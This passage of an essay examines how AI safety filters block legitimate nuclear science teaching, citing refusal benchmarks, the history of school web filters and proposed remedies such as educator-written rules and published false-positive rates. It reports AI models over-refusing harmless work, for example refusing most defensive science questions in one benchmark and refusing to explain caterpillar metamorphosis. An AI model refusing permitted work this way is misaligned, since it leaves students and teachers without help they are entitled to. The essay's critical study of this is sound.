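| Radiation protection | Lethal dose, contamination, strong sources | Whether the aim is to reduce people's exposure or increase it |
| Nuclear medicine | Isotopes, reactors, sometimes highly enriched uranium | Whether it concerns patients and supply or getting hold of a source to misuse |
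| Treaty verification | Undeclared plants, diverted material, warheads | Whether it asks how inspectors find cheating or how to hide a particular activity |
| History of the bomb | Manhattan Project, Hiroshima, bomb types | Whether it asks what people did and why, or for design details that histories leave out |

The fuel cycle is where a keyword list would probably do most damage, because students can't do the exercises without the listed words. Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026), in *NuclearQAv2*, collected 1,239 questions based on a standard nuclear engineering textbook. One asks how much natural uranium is needed to make a certain amount of enriched fuel. A keyword list would probably flag it, but a harm classifier should let it through, since the student only has to balance quantities and learns nothing about how to build or run a plant. (The authors work at Los Alamos, one of the American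 weapons laboratories, and evidently saw no problem in publishing it.)

A lecture on nuclear medicine can pass a keyword list but be blocked by a broad topic classifier. In radiation protection, the same fact is often useful for both preventing and causing harm. For example, a safety officer and someone who wants to hurt people both need to know what dose causes illness. The classifier has to judge by the rest of the request, which in a course will usually mention shielding, dose limits or treatment.

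Treaty verification is probably the hardest topic to filter. International inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons, and a student can't learn how inspectors catch cheating without learning how states have cheated. A reasonable rule would allow published cases and general methods, and block help with hiding a specific facility. It would still block some thesis students, because writing a good thesis on verification involves working out what inspectors might miss.

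### Direct evidence is thin

The largest study to count refusals on nuclear subjects used policy questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a government should do in 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording and put each version to each model five times. Only six of the 380,560 responses were refusals. In one, the Chinese model GLM-4.7 declined to advise on whether Russia should join a ban on nuclear tests because such decisions were beyond its role, which seems to reflect caution about politics more than about weapons.

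Nearly every prompt contained words that a crude keyword list would catch, and some of the answer options involved building or using a bomb. So these models, at least as Jensen and colleagues accessed them, don't refuse a prompt just because it mentions nuclear weapons. This is encouraging for teachers of history and treaties, but it's weak evidence for a physics course, since the models only had to choose among listed policies, not explain enrichment. The Claude model in the test, Sonnet 4.5, also predates the broad filters Anthropic introduced with Fable.

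The questions that Yuchi and colleagues collected are much closer to coursework, but the team reported only accuracy, so a refusal would count as a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 answered about 79% correctly, so it can't have refused more than about 21%. On the calculations it scored 72%, against 79% for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The gap could come from refusals or from worse arithmetic, and the published scores don't show which. Some failures seem to have had little to do with nuclear knowledge. A small Mistral model scored 38% on the true-or-false and yes-or-no questions, where guessing should get about half right, so it probably often gave no usable answer. Yuchi and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models.

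Accuracy scores can be badly misleading when a content filter blocks a model's answers, as an example from outside nuclear science shows. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), which tests models on puzzles hidden in stories, a filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, but the model scored between 0.91 and 1 on the 14 it answered. Counting the blocks as wrong answers would put it near the bottom of the ranking.

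The most worrying figures come from *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). Its 600 harmless questions, written with help from language models, keep the alarming words of dangerous questions but change the purpose to defence, detection or emergency response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of these, DeepSeek-R1 54.7% and GPT-5.4 26%. Radiation protection consists largely of questions with those purposes, so its teachers have some reason to worry. But the rates combine 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law, and the dangerous materials come from official lists that mostly cover chemicals, pathogens and drugs. The questions are also meant to be hard cases, which are far less common on an ordinary problem sheet.

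Practitioners' accounts don't fill the gap. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in May 2025, fourteen teams spent a day using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models for research on fission and fusion. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong values, papers behind paywalls and unusable code among the main limitations in its summary, which doesn't mention refusals. But one team deliberately avoided export-controlled and sensitive topics, so the lack of reported refusals may partly reflect what people chose to ask. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that he uses AI every day and that it gets him "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but he was talking about the need for experts to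 check its work.

These researchers work at national laboratories and may have access that students lack. Signed accounts of blocked nuclear lessons are hard to find, which could mean that blocks are rare or that blocked students turn to a textbook and don't report it. This evidence suggests that the models tested are unlikely to refuse nuclear subjects broadly, but the refusal rate on actual coursework is unknown.

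### What happened with school web filters

American schools have used automated filters for more than twenty years. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 makes filtering a condition of certain federal subsidies, mainly to block pornography. In 2002 the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation now called KFF, published a study of how the filters affected searches for health information. According to KFF Health News' *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says*, University of Michigan researchers tested six filtering programs at three settings by searching for 24 health topics and for pornographic terms.

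NDTV reported the average rates below. The last column is the third divided by the second, which corresponds to *d*/*f*, the detection rate over the false-positive rate.

| Setting | Health pages blocked | Pornographic pages blocked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% | 62 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% | 18 |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% | 3.8 |

Moving from the loosest to the strictest setting blocked another 4 percentage points of the pornography and nearly 23 points of the health pages. The last step alone blocked another 19 points of the health pages and one point of the pornography. PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reported that the setting mattered more than which company's software a school had bought.

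The filters blocked pages on the most sensitive subject, sexual health, more often than average. The Advocate's *Study: Internet filters block sexual health, HIV/AIDS information* (2002) reports that they blocked nearly 9% of sexual health sites at the loosest setting and about half at the strictest. These pages shared the most vocabulary with pornography. Schwartz (2002), in a New York Times report, listed "safe sex", "condoms" and "jock itch" among the terms that the filters tended to block. Similarly, a chatbot with a low average false-positive rate across all science could still wrongly block a much larger share of a nuclear engineering class's questions.

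Schools could mostly have avoided this by choosing the loosest setting, but few did. Only one of 20 surveyed school districts and library systems used it, according to InternetNews' *Study: Net Filtering Blocks Useful Content*. The researchers wanted strict settings to follow from a "conscious and informed policy decision", as quoted by The Communication Initiative. Administrators who choose a strict setting avoid complaints from angry parents, and students who can't find a page about contraception rarely complain. Letting schools control a chatbot's nuclear filter might therefore make it stricter.

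Nuclear filters probably face a similar trade-off. Once a filter catches most of the material it is meant to block, tightening it further tends to block related material too, and teaching material is the most closely related. The figures for the old filters don't apply to harm classifiers, because those filters largely ignored context, while a harm classifier can distinguish a safety lesson from a harmful request at least some of the time.

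A student who sees one pornographic page suffers a small harm, and this happens often, while help with a nuclear weapon could contribute to a catastrophe but is extremely rarely requested. A developer might therefore accept blocking 19 lessons to block one more weapon maker, but because weapon makers are so rare, the real number of lessons blocked for each one would be far larger.

### Lost lessons and the textbook on the shelf

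A single block can delay a student by a few minutes, leave them without an explanation, or force a teacher to drop a planned exercise. Repeated blocks could also lead teachers to leave out lectures on enrichment or weapons history because they expect trouble, which would be harder to notice. The Oak Ridge team that avoided sensitive topics was presumably thinking of export law, but a teacher worried about having an account flagged might make the same choice. Nobody seems to have measured whether repeated blocks change what teachers cover.

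It's harder to believe that filters will noticeably reduce the number of people trained in nuclear safety and non-proliferation. Blocks would have to be common in coursework, students would have to lack a good substitute, and some would have to give up the subject as a result. There's no evidence for even the first of these conditions. The concern still deserves some weight because the people lost would include future inspectors and radiation safety officers, whose work prevents the same harm the filter is meant to prevent.

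Textbooks are still available, and so are models without a provider's filter. In the test by Yuchi and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B, which a university can run on its own computers, had the highest overall score, at 79%, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's closed models. Specialist tools are also appearing. A student researcher at Texas A&M is building an application that answers questions about nuclear science from a collection of documents (Texas A&M Engineering, 2025). Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, describes an assistant called NIVA, made for the nuclear industry. These tools are more useful to researchers and plant staff than to a school class, and one built on a filtered commercial model may inherit the filter.

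This defence of broad filters also weakens the case for them. If a student can easily get the same material from a textbook or an open model, so can a weapon maker, and blocking it protects almost nobody. A broad filter can help security only to the extent that the chatbot adds something the textbook lacks, such as patient explanation at the reader's own level, and students lose that same help. So for ordinary coursework, the harm to students and the security benefit are either both small or both real. Since nearly everyone who asks is a student, it's difficult to see how blocking does more good than harm.

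The argument against blocking weakens as requests become more specific. A strong model may answer a detailed question about plant equipment well where an open model doesn't, and few courses need such detail. Blocking these questions could be justified even if it hinders some teaching.

### Remedies for teaching

A developer could start by asking nuclear educators to review the rules. Lecturers could use their syllabuses to write the list of harmless content in a classifier's constitution, which wouldn't require a security clearance. They would know, for example, that a course on verification has to discuss hidden nuclear plants, which a general safety team might overlook. People with clearances would need to decide where the dangerous details begin. Each group could write its own part, and most disagreements would concern a narrow band of advanced material.

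More specific notices would also help. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) quotes the notice that Fable users saw in July, which grouped "coding, cybersecurity or biology work" together and left users to guess which had caused the problem. Some filters give even less information. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes an experiment in which two Chinese providers, Z.ai and Moonshot, rejected long prompts of ordinary encyclopedia text. Their error messages didn't identify the passage responsible, and the researchers needed 105 requests to find what had set off Moonshot's filter.

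If a lecturer uploads a term's notes, a filter could likewise block the other two hundred pages because of one paragraph on reprocessing. Testing the lesson the evening before might not help, since Moonshot's filter passed a prompt twice and then blocked the identical prompt ten times in a row.

An attacker can also use a precise notice to learn which wording to change. A sensible compromise would be for the notice to name the subject and the page or document concerned, but leave out the score and the exact phrase. For nuclear topics, the notice should also avoid implying that a blocked passage is accurate or secret.

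Appeals make more sense before term than during a lesson, which would be over before anybody read the appeal. Web filters offer a partial precedent. Woznicki (2002), in *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information*, reported that health organisations usually didn't know that filters were blocking their pages. Richardson, the study's author, suggested a single site where people could check, and the filter company N2H2 said it already ran a checking service for its own product. A chatbot provider could similarly let a department submit its reading list and problem sheets to find out what would be blocked, and have a person review disputed items. If the service accepted only published course material from recognised institutions, attackers would learn little more from it than they could by typing the same exercises into the chatbot. For advanced courses, a university could also apply for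 verified access.

The easiest remedy is to publish false-positive rates on coursework. The NNSA test found no false positives, but it used only about 80 harmless prompts, and much larger sets of questions already exist, such as the 1,239 textbook questions. *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) adds 100 written by experts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the exam that American reactor operators must pass, which covers reactor physics, plant systems and emergency procedures.

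If a filter passed all 1,239 textbook questions, its block rate on similar questions would be below about 0.24%, with 95% confidence. In a class of 30 students who each ask 50 questions a term, that would mean fewer than four blocked questions on average, compared with 75 at a block rate of 5%.

The developer should report results for each topic separately, because a good average could hide a filter that blocks half the questions on treaty verification. If 200 questions on a topic all passed the filter, the estimated upper limit on that topic's block rate would be about 1.5%. The developer should also count handovers to a weaker model separately from refusals, and include real tutoring conversations as well as exam questions. An outside group could do most of this with an ordinary account.
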